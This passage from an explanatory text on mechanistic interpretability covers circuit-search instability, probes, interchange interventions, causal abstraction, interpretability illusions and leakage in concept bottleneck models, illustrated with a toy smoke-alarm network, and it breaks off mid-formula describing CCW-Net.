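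Small errors in the scores can produce large differences in the resulting circuit, because each connection is either included or excluded. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and searched for the circuit again each time, using the approximate scores. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The overlap was about 0.8 with freshly generated or paraphrased prompts.

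Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. On the task with years, two searches in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 differed in how they averaged the scores and what they replaced activations with. One found 10 connections and the other 28, with 3 in common (an overlap of 0.086). Yet both circuits gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts, so agreement with the full model doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that fits. On the gift task, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but this is weaker evidence about mechanisms because none of the circuits found there agreed with the full model on more than about a third of prompts.

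The strength of the corruption also matters. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its words. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuit changed with the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that with slightly less noise than a well-known experiment used, the model could still recover the right answer.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also advise researchers to vary the settings and the type of corruption, and to report any result that appears under only one choice. Their exact scores cover only GPT-2 small and two tasks. Their circuits all come from one family of approximate methods, so better estimates may remove part of the instability. Using more prompts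 would not remove real differences between prompts, but it would show how large they are.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend finding candidate components by patching one at a time, using prompts that differ in a single respect. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend corrupting all components outside it at once, using prompts that vary everything the circuit should respond to. It makes sense to use new prompts for the confirmation, because components picked for high scores on one sample will tend to score lower on the next.

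A further control is to make the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen components, which shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing any components that strongly. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with a small image classifier. They picked eight filters (units that respond to a visual pattern) associated with a class such as "dog" and multiplied their activations by 30 to 70. This switched the prediction to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for eight random filters. Setting the chosen filters to zero lowered accuracy on images of the class by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for random ones.

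## Testing whether an internal variable represents smoke

In the experiment just described, eight filters accounted for much of the prediction "dog". But those filters might respond to fur, or to the lawns where people photograph their dogs. Similarly, patching can show that a unit affects the predicted alarm without showing that it tracks smoke. To call the unit a smoke variable, we need evidence that its activation changes with the smoke in the picture, and that the rest of the network uses that activation as information about smoke.

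### What a probe can read

A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from a network's activations. To probe for smoke, a researcher records one layer's activations on many pictures, labels each picture as smoky or clear, and fits a classifier, often linear, to the activations. If the classifier also works on new pictures, smoke is "decodable" from that layer.

A probe can predict smoke accurately from activations that track something else. Suppose a probe reads a unit that responds only to flames, and predicts smoke whenever the unit is on. In the first section's workshop records, it would be right on 94.8% of days, only slightly better than the 91.6% for a probe that always predicts clear air.

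A probe can also find information about smoke that the network doesn't use. Suppose the first layer has one unit for flames and another for smoke, and the later layers use only the flame unit. A probe on the smoke unit makes no errors, but overwriting that unit never changes the output. A more powerful probe wouldn't reveal that the unit is unused. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only how much information the activations contain about the concept. The picture contains information about smoke, so a powerful enough probe would succeed on the raw pixels.

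Joshi and colleagues describe two checks from earlier work. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict random labels. If a probe can learn these labels too, its accuracy may come from its capacity to memorise. Elazar and colleagues erased the information that a probe had used and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They found that how easily a probe could read a property from the activations did not predict how much the model relied on it. A probe can therefore suggest where to look for a smoke variable, but we need an intervention to find out whether the network uses it.

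### Swapping smoke between two inputs

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in a network and in a simple causal model that the network is supposed to implement, and compares the results. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in one hidden unit, and then adds the third.

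For the input 1, 3, 5, the causal model computes 1 + 3 = 4 and then 4 + 5 = 9. For 4, 5, 6, its intermediate sum is 4 + 5 = 9. Replacing the 4 in the first calculation with this intermediate sum gives 9 + 5 = 14. We then patch the hidden unit's activation from the network's run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 3, 5. An output of 14 is evidence that the unit plays the role of the intermediate sum. Ordinary patching would show only that the output had changed.

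To state this generally, let N(b; M ← M(s)) be the network's output on a base input b when component M has its value from a source input s. Let G(b; S ← S(s)) be the causal model's output after the matching swap of its variable S. The interchange intervention accuracy over n pairs of inputs is the share of swaps on which the two agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ; M ← M(sᵢ)) = G(bᵢ; S ← S(sᵢ))]

Here 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if false. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing, and the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

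Suppose a network receives a picture, which may show smoke, and a reading from a heat sensor. The causal model predicts an alarm if there is smoke or heat. The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. After smoke is swapped, the causal model predicts an alarm if there is smoke in the source or heat in the base. The table compares three networks, all of which predict the alarm perfectly.

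| What the tested unit tracks | What the output depends on | Correct inputs, of 4 | Correct swaps, of 16 | Correct swaps, of the 4 that should change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoke | this unit or heat | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| smoke without heat | this unit or heat | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| smoke | other units only | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The unit for "smoke without heat" is off when there is both smoke and heat. This doesn't matter in ordinary use, because heat sets off the alarm anyway. But if we copy the unit's value from an input with smoke and heat into a run on the empty workshop, the network predicts no alarm, while the causal model predicts one. Copying the same value into a run with smoke alone also wrongly turns off the alarm.

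The unit that nothing reads still scores 75% because most swaps shouldn't change the output, so an accuracy of 75% is no evidence of a smoke variable here. Counting only the swaps that should change the output avoids this problem, but it misses one of the two errors of the unit for "smoke without heat", where a swap changes an output that should have stayed the same. Reporting both figures is safer.

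### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues place these tests within a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. The theory starts with an alignment, which assigns a group of variables in the network to each variable in the simple model and maps the group's values to values of the simple variable. For example, the smoke variable might correspond to a pair of neurons and take the value "smoke" whenever their activations sum to more than 1. The groups can't overlap, and some of the network's variables may not belong to any group.

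An alignment gives us two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the simple model. The other, written ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate:

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the simple model under ω(i)

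We then get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome or translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how closely this condition is met, comparing only the outputs.

Complete mediation is a special case. If we reduce a network to its input, one set of activations and its output, the activations mediate the whole effect exactly when the reduced model has no direct arrow from input to output. A whole layer can meet this condition whether or not it represents smoke, as the previous section explained. To show that a layer contains a smoke variable, we also have to divide its activations into those that mean "smoke" and those that mean "no smoke", and show that the output responds correctly when we swap one for the other.

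Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the full test on a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. Each shape is one of three kinds, so there are 81 possible inputs. Each swap starts with one input, then replaces the result for one pair with that from a second input and the result for the other pair with that from a third, which gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. A small network whose weights they set by hand agreed with the algorithm on all of them. A network that learns the task from examples is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance which activations to swap.

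### Searching for the direction

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction in a layer's activations that plays the role of a chosen variable. Let h_b and h_s be the lists of activations for the base and the source, and let v be a direction of length 1. The reading along v is the sum of the activations weighted by the entries of v, written v·h. To swap this reading, we replace h_b with:

ĥ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v

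This moves the base's activations along v until the reading matches the source's, and changes nothing at right angles to v. For a variable that needs more than one dimension, the method rotates the coordinate system and swaps several of the new coordinates.

To find v, the researcher runs swaps on many pairs of inputs and adjusts v so that the network's output matches the causal model's output more often. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

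Suppose two neurons carry both smoke S and heat H, with activations 0.6S − 0.8H and 0.8S + 0.6H. Projecting these activations onto the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) gives exactly S, so v tracks smoke alone. A base input with heat and no smoke has activations (−0.8, 0.6), and a source input with smoke and no heat has (0.6, 0.8). Replacing the base's reading along v, which is 0, with the source's, which is 1, gives (−0.8, 0.6) + (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.2, 1.4). These are the activations for smoke and heat together. Swapping only the first neuron gives (0.6, 0.6), which doesn't match any of the four combinations of smoke and heat.

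This search gives stronger evidence than a probe that a direction represents smoke, because it finds a direction that changes the output as a change in smoke should, not just one that predicts smoke. But the search selects for the expected output, so it may find a direction that produces it for some other reason.

### When two inputs always agree

An explanation can pass every test and still be wrong about the cause. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a minimal example. Applied to the alarm, the example is a network with one input for flames and one for smoke. An internal unit copies the flame input, and the output copies that unit. In every test picture, flames and smoke are either both present or both absent.

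The explanation "smoke → unit → alarm" gives the correct values for the unit and the output on both kinds of picture. It also predicts the output correctly when we set the unit's value ourselves. It therefore counts as a causal abstraction on these inputs, even though smoke has no effect on the network's output. On a picture of flames without smoke, the explanation predicts silence, but the network predicts an alarm.

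One commenter suggests adding the condition that both inputs are equal, which would specify where the explanation applies. Explanations that hold only for typical inputs can be useful. The post's author replies that the condition makes the predictions correct but that the explanation still misdescribes the mechanism. Another commenter points out that the problem is general, because for any explanation and any finite set of test inputs, we can construct a network that fits the explanation on all of them but not on a new one. The author agrees and concludes that researchers should think more about the assumptions that would justify their methods.

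For the alarm, we can edit a picture to remove the smoke and leave the flames, even if the records contain no such day, and a single picture of this kind refutes the explanation. Some other concepts are harder to separate. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a direction that seems to represent honesty. If the honest texts in the test set are also the formal ones, the direction could equally represent formality, and the researcher needs a second set of texts in which honesty and formality don't always occur together.

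### Mappings that compute the answer themselves

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of the activations. If we allow any reversible mapping, a network can pass the test without having learned the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports interchange intervention accuracies of over 80% in networks with random weights.

A small example shows how a mapping can perform the computation that a hypothesis attributes to the network. Suppose a layer contains three numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is the finished answer, which is 1 if there is smoke or heat. The other two record smoke and heat separately, but the later layers ignore them and copy the first number to the output. A hypothesis that the later layers combine separate smoke and heat values from this layer would therefore be false.

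The proposer describes the layer with three new coordinates: smoke, heat, and an "error" that is 0 when the finished answer is correct and 1 when it isn't. The mapping is reversible because we can work out the answer from these coordinates. The error is 0 for every input. To test the proposal, we replace the smoke coordinate with its value from another input and translate back into the original numbers. Because the error is still 0, the translation must set the answer to "source smoke or base heat". All 16 swaps come out right, but the mapping combined smoke and heat during the translation, and the later layers only copied the result.

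A rotation can't carry out this translation, so limiting the search to rotations excludes the trick. But the limit can also exclude real representations, because a network may represent a concept in a way that no rotation can isolate. Geiger and colleagues give the example of "onion" representations in small recurrent networks. They prefer a theory that permits any reversible mapping, and they treat each proposed mapping as a hypothesis to test. The results from random networks suggest a control for such a test. We can train the same kind of mapping for the same amount of time on a network with random weights, and count only accuracy above what it achieves there as evidence about the trained network.

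### Several algorithms that fit one network

Even simple mappings can support more than one explanation. Suppose the network that adds three numbers has three hidden units, each holding one of the numbers, and an output that adds all three in one step. To test the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers first, we run it on 1, 3, 5 but set the first two units to their values from 4, 5, 6. The output is 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as the hypothesis predicts. To test the rival hypothesis that it adds the last two first, we set the last two units instead. The output is 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, which is also as predicted.

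Both hypotheses score 100% on all possible inputs, but both are wrong about the order of the steps. Requiring a single direction doesn't help, because the sum of two units is itself a direction. A researcher who tested only one of them might well have reported it as the network's algorithm.

Joshi and colleagues recommend describing the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, which they call an equivalence class. Under every hypothesis in this example, the output is the sum of the three numbers and each number contributes independently of the others, so a researcher can report both facts. To choose between the orders of addition, we would need a further requirement on what counts as a step, such as that each step happens in a separate layer.

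This also applies to researchers who first find a circuit and then interpret it. The two searches described in the previous section found very different circuits for the same task, and those circuits could have led to different interpretations of the same behaviour.

### A direction that opens a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping a direction can change the output through a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Suppose the test pictures again show flames and smoke together or not at all, and that a network has three relevant units:

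- f is 1 when there are flames.
- d is 1 when there is smoke, but no later layer reads it.
- z is 0 on every picture, but the output would respond if it changed.

The network predicts an alarm when f + 2z is above 0.5. Because z is 0 on every picture, only flames affect the prediction, and swapping z has no effect. Swapping d also has no effect, because nothing in the network uses it.

Next, we swap the reading along the direction that weights d and z equally. If the base is the empty workshop and the source is a fire, the swap raises both d and z by 0.5. Then f + 2z = 0 + 1 = 1, and the network predicts an alarm. If we exchange base and source, the swap lowers both by 0.5, so f + 2z = 1 − 1 = 0, and the network predicts no alarm. Interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. A search for a smoke direction could therefore select this one, because d supplies the information about smoke and z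 influences the output, even though d and z are unrelated in ordinary operation.

We can detect the illusion here by swapping d and z separately. But in a large network the two parts may be spread over many neurons, and a researcher has to work out which part of a direction varies between inputs and which part affects the output. Wu and colleagues disputed how often such illusions occur in practice in a published reply.

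### Activations that no input produces

The dormant route responded because the swap gave z a value it never has on a real picture. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often produce unnatural activations. If the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius r, one input may lie at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), measured from the centre. Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41r from the centre. The paper proves that making every possible swap of this kind produces some values outside the natural region, for almost any shape of region other than a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

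They also tested three common methods in real networks, and all three produced activations outside the natural range. The methods were distributed alignment search, adding the average difference between two groups of activations, and replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents them with a small number of features.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer depends only on the sum of two neurons, raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes nothing downstream. A departure is misleading if it activates a route like the one through z, or if it causes a change that the test doesn't measure. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. The 0.5 shifts don't affect a claim about the output, but they would affect a claim about what each neuron contributes to the sum.

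Grant and colleagues propose adding a term called the counterfactual latent loss to the search. It penalises altered activations for departing from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy. A version applied only to the directions under test also improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues describe the loss as a first step because it penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones.

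In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether the distance from natural activations reveals the harmful cases. They planted hidden routes in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each route began with units that an intervention could switch on but that stayed off on every test prompt, so planting the routes didn't change the models' answers. Liu and Chen then turned the routes off again to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

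Distributed alignment search relied heavily on the planted routes when trained on the altered models. In a task about gender pronouns, routes that pushed individual units outside their normal range supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of successful swaps.

Two standard measures of distance from natural activations were worse than chance at detecting the false successes in this task. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so the false successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones at the place of the swap. Checking that the swapped activations look normal is therefore not enough.

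Liu and Chen's own test repeats the swap while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If most of the decision disappears, the swap relied on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden route pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

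These experiments show that the search exploits hidden routes where they exist, but the routes were artificial. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal. These illusions may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but the test often misses routes that keep every neuron within its normal range.

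### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which quantity they want to know, which interventions they made, and which alternatives remain. The table uses the first section's example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. It lists claims that go beyond each kind of evidence and what would be needed to support them.

| Evidence | A claim that goes further | What that claim needs |
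|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from one layer | The model uses this layer to decide whether to refuse | Interventions on the layer |
| Replacing activations changes how often the model refuses | This is the mechanism of refusal | Tests of whether it is necessary, and of other possible routes |
| One change makes the model refuse a prompt with which it had complied | The change would work on other prompts | Tests on those prompts, or a causal model that covers them |

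A probe might predict refusal because an earlier layer represents something else, such as an aggressive tone, that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. Replacing the probed activations excludes that explanation. But a direction that reliably produces refusals may combine several concepts, or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, so controlling refusal with a direction doesn't show that the direction represents refusal.

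Published claims often go further than this. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5% allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The share was 47% when they left out phrases that may just be convention. Common examples were "encodes" for the result of a probe and "the circuit" for the result of patching. Language models classified the claims and people checked some of the classifications, but agreement between the models was only moderate. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measured wording, not whether the findings were correct.

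They also classify patching as evidence about interventions rather than counterfactuals, because a counterfactual requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. For raw activations, the network is such a model. We can rerun it on the same input under any intervention, so we can find out whether it would have refused a particular prompt if a certain activation had been 0.3.

Rerunning the network can't by itself settle whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. We first have to decide which activations count as recognising harm, and whether other things, such as the model's representation of the user's tone, should stay the same. Different choices can lead to different answers, and we can't determine which choice is right by rerunning the network.

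The alarm network with the unit for "smoke without heat" has the same problem. Suppose we ask whether the network would have predicted an alarm in the empty workshop if it had detected smoke. The answer is yes if we copy the unit's value from an input with smoke alone, but no if we copy it from an input with smoke and heat. Both runs are exact and both source inputs contain smoke, but the answers differ because the unit has no single value that means "smoke".

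## Building the mediator into the architecture

A trained network may have no smoke variable to find. Engineers can instead build one in, using the two-stage predictor from the first section. One function, g, estimates the smoke from a picture x. A second function, f, computes the probability of an alarm from that estimate alone, so the whole predictor is f(g(x)).

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. A concept bottleneck is a layer with one unit for each human-named concept, and the model computes its prediction only from this layer. Each training example must include the true value of every concept as well as the input and the outcome, but the trained model needs only the input.

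### Three ways to train the two stages

Let c be the true concepts, y the outcome, L_C the loss for wrong concepts and L_Y the loss for wrong outcomes. Koh and colleagues compare three training methods:

| Method | First stage, g | Second stage, f |
|---|---|---|
| independent | minimises L_C(g(x), c) | minimises L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concepts |
| sequential | as above, then fixed | minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), using the estimated concepts |
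| joint | minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) | trained together with g on the same sum |

In joint training, λ sets how much weight the concepts get. If λ is 0, the network can use the slots for anything that helps it predict the outcome.

They tested the methods on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was recognising 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

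| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| same network, no concept training | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the X-rays. It lets a user correct a slot and see how the prediction changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the estimated X-ray concepts with their true values, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

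A bottleneck can also make a model less likely to rely on shortcuts. In another experiment, each species appeared against its own type of background in training and a different one in the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and the background predicted it poorly. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to help in this way.

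### What the design guarantees

If we hold all the slots fixed, the output stays the same whatever the picture shows. The pure direct effect of the picture on the output, bypassing the layer, is therefore exactly zero. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for untested pictures, and training cannot change it.

The guarantee fails if the network has a side channel from the input to the output. Some designers add one because their concepts don't cover everything that matters. Koh and colleagues point out that a side channel prevents clean interventions on a single concept, because it may also carry information about that concept.

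However, any whole layer of an ordinary network also mediates the entire effect. A bottleneck's wiring doesn't ensure that the slot named "smoke" tracks smoke, or that it tracks nothing else.

A slot may track the wrong thing if the first stage learns a shortcut, such as estimating smoke from flames. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for such problems by mapping which pixels influenced each concept in the bird task. The slot for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the slot for leg colour didn't respond to the leg. They caution that the mapping methods may be unsuitable for bottlenecks.

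The guarantee also applies only to the model. Koh and colleagues stress that they intervene on the predicted concept, "not on that concept in reality". Their example is swelling, which may predict arthritis well without causing it. Changing the model's "swelling" value then changes the predicted grade, although making a knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

### A smoke score that also reports fire

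Most bottlenecks don't pass on a plain yes or no. They pass on a score between 0 and 1, which leaves room for other information. Consider the earlier alarm that sounds with probability 0.9 when there is fire and smoke, 0.8 with smoke alone, 0.3 with fire alone and 0 with neither. A jointly trained model with a single slot, for smoke, might learn these values:

| Picture | Score in the "smoke" slot | Predicted probability of alarm |
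|---|---|---|
| fire and smoke | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| smoke only | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| fire only | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.03 | 0 |

Leakage occurs when a concept's slot carries information other than the named concept. Suppose the "smoke" slot outputs 0.97 for smoke with fire and 0.93 for smoke without fire. With a threshold of 0.5, the slot always classifies smoke correctly, but the second stage can use the exact score to tell whether there is also fire.

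If we edit the flames out of a smoky picture, the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.8, even though the amount of smoke hasn't changed. So part of fire's effect on the prediction doesn't pass through smoke, even though all of it passes through the layer.

Training favours this arrangement because it improves the predictions. Suppose that half the days have fires, and that 90% of those days and 10% of the others have smoke. If the model can pass on only "smoke" or "no smoke", the best predictions are 0.89 and 0.03, and the loss is 0.347 bits per day. With the four scores, the loss falls to 0.291, but the scores add a concept loss of 0.050 bits because they are further from 0 and 1 than they could be. If λ is 1, the leaky model's total loss is 0.341, which is still lower than 0.347. If λ is 2, its total rises to 0.391, and the model limited to "smoke" or "no smoke" has the lower loss.

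A larger λ doesn't rule out leakage, though. Scores of 0.9997 and 0.9993, with 0.0007 and 0.0003 for clear air, would carry the same information with about a hundredth of the concept loss. The second stage would have to respond to much smaller differences.

Leakage also makes it harder to correct the model. Suppose there is smoke without a fire, the model misses the smoke, and a user sets the slot to 1. The nearest score the second stage was trained on is 0.97, so it will probably predict about 0.9 when the right answer is 0.8. Like the unit for "smoke without heat" in the previous section, this slot has no single value that means "smoke".

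### Experiments that found leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues trained X-ray models with only one concept each. For comparison, a second stage given the true value of that concept graded arthritis with a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The independent models did about as well, but the joint models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single slot must have carried information beyond the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that works as intended.

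Sequential training can also leak, even though the first stage learns the concepts before the outcome plays any part. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so both concepts were always false. A model that used only the concepts would have been right half the time, but the sequential model was right 69% of the time.

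The first stage was not trained to help the second. Its score for "is a 4" still varied with the shape of the digit, even when the digit was clearly not a 4, and the second stage learned to use this variation. Independent training avoids the problem because the second stage is trained only on the true values, which never vary here.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to predict whether at least two of three independent conditions held, but gave it labelled slots for only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A network that used the true values of those two conditions reached 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 by encoding the third condition in the two slots.

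One remedy adds an unlabelled slot for the missing condition. This didn't work reliably, because the slot often failed to capture that condition and the labelled slots kept leaking information. A second remedy removes correlations between slots, but uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. In a test with digits, each concept remained predictable from every slot.

Even true yes-or-no answers can convey much of an image if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues made up meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random boundary an image's pixel values fell on. Given 100 of these concepts, a model could tell odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy using the true answers and 92% using the estimated scores. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if d numbers describing an image are enough to separate the classes with straight boundaries, then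 on the order of d random concept scores will usually preserve that separation. It proposes arranging the concepts in a tree of m decisions, which needs about m times as many random concepts to leak as much information.

### Measuring leakage

To measure leakage, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare a slot with the concept it is named after. If ĉ is the slot's value and c the true concept, the slot's leakage score is:

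max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and I is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the example above, knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the alarm by 0.704 bits, and knowing the true smoke value reduces it by 0.648 bits. The uncertainty about the alarm is 0.995 bits, so the leakage score is (0.704 − 0.648) / 0.995 = 0.056. A second score measures how much extra information the slots carry about each other.

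Concept accuracy can't replace a measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that estimated the concepts with over 99% accuracy and predicted the outcome with 99% accuracy. When they gave both models the true concepts, one did as well as a second stage trained on true concepts. The other did 30 percentage points worse, because it relied on information that the true concepts don't contain. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

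Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to four main causes:

- **Too little weight on the concepts.** Raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero. When λ was too high, the models failed to learn the task.
- **Slots that can hold too much.** Yes-or-no concepts leaked more through unbounded scores than through probabilities.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
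- **A second stage that is too simple.** If it can only add up the slots, but the outcome depends on combinations of concepts, the first stage may encode those combinations in the slots. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

Concept embedding models give each concept a list of numbers. They are often more accurate than ordinary bottlenecks, but Parisini and colleagues attribute this largely to leakage. In the bird task, these models stayed about as accurate when their designers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

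A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the score for four designs, training each once. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the outcome directly from the image, so the information bypasses its concept slots instead of leaking through them.

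*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that would catch both problems. The researcher shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so the labels carry no information about the image or the outcome, and retrains the model. A model that can use only the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. The paper's new design passed, while an earlier one with continuous scores leaked strongly. Because the test retrains the model, it measures how much a design can leak, not how much a particular trained model does.

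### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train the stages independently and round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for models of this kind. (The random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues don't contradict this, because the score subtracts whatever the true concepts already convey.)

How much accuracy a bottleneck loses depends on how well its concepts cover the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird models given only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled activations alongside the concepts identified 73.3%.

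With a second yes-or-no slot for fire, our alarm model could make all four predictions correctly without leakage, and the route that bypasses smoke would run through a named variable. Parisini and colleagues advise designers to check for missing concepts first, by training second stages of increasing complexity on the true concepts. If none of these stages performs well and no further concepts are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a bottleneck.

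Espinosa Zarlenga considers this too strict, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. He argues for "benign leakage", where the network keeps the extra information apart from the part of each slot that a user would correct. To encourage this, he adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts the outcome when every concept has its true value:

average of L_Y(f(g(x) with the concept slots set to c), y)

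In the workshop, setting the smoke slot to exactly 0 or 1 would erase any information about fire stored there. The network would have to keep that information elsewhere, and the second stage would have to learn what 0 and 1 mean.

The 73.3% model was trained with this loss. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five activations that mattered most for each species with those in the independently trained model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two independently trained models. Without the added loss, the average was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model used the named concepts much as the strict one did, and that leakage doesn't have to make corrections ineffective.

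These results support his claim about corrections, but not a claim of complete mediation. The 500 extra activations are a bypass, and the additional accuracy depends on information that the 22 concepts lack. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. If its concepts describe only the tumour, it may learn to use the slot for tumour grade to encode signs that the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change what the model assumes about the spread. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss is meant to prevent this, but the doctor still couldn't see all the reasons for the recommendation. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leaked information may include shortcuts that fail in new conditions, but doesn't address this concern.

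### Adding arrows between concepts

In an ordinary bottleneck, every concept affects the output directly and none affects another. Suppose a model has slots for fire and smoke, and predicts an alarm with probability 0.9 for a picture that shows both. If we switch the fire slot off, the smoke slot stays on, and the probability falls only to 0.8. This is the model's prediction for smoke without a fire, not for what would have happened if nobody had lit the fire.

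De Felice and colleagues (2025) and Dominici and colleagues (2025) developed models that arrange the concepts in a causal graph. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains that some concepts in these models feed into other concepts instead of directly into the output. If the graph has an arrow from fire to smoke, switching off the fire slot also changes the smoke estimate. If the model computes smoke from fire alone, the probability of smoke falls to 0.1 and the probability of an alarm falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The model can therefore represent fire's total effect as well as its direct effect.

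The model predicts the effect of an intervention correctly only if the graph's arrows are correct. A model with the arrow from smoke to fire could fit the same records, but switching off fire would leave its smoke estimate unchanged. A graph also doesn't prevent leakage, because a score in the smoke slot can still carry information about things other than smoke.

### CCW-Net

Rountree and colleagues published a different approach, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), in November 2026. It freezes a trained network and replaces the final stage with a concept bottleneck. It uses mediation analysis during training to shape how much each concept affects the output.

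A small network, the encoder, turns the last internal layer of the fixed network into one vector (a list of numbers) per concept. Training pushes the vector's length towards 1 if the concept is present, or "active", and towards 0 if it is absent. The vector's direction is free to express how the concept appears in a particular situation. A final component, the head, computes each output from the vectors M₁, M₂ and so on:

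output = tanh(b + Σⱼ αⱼ (w·Mⱼ))

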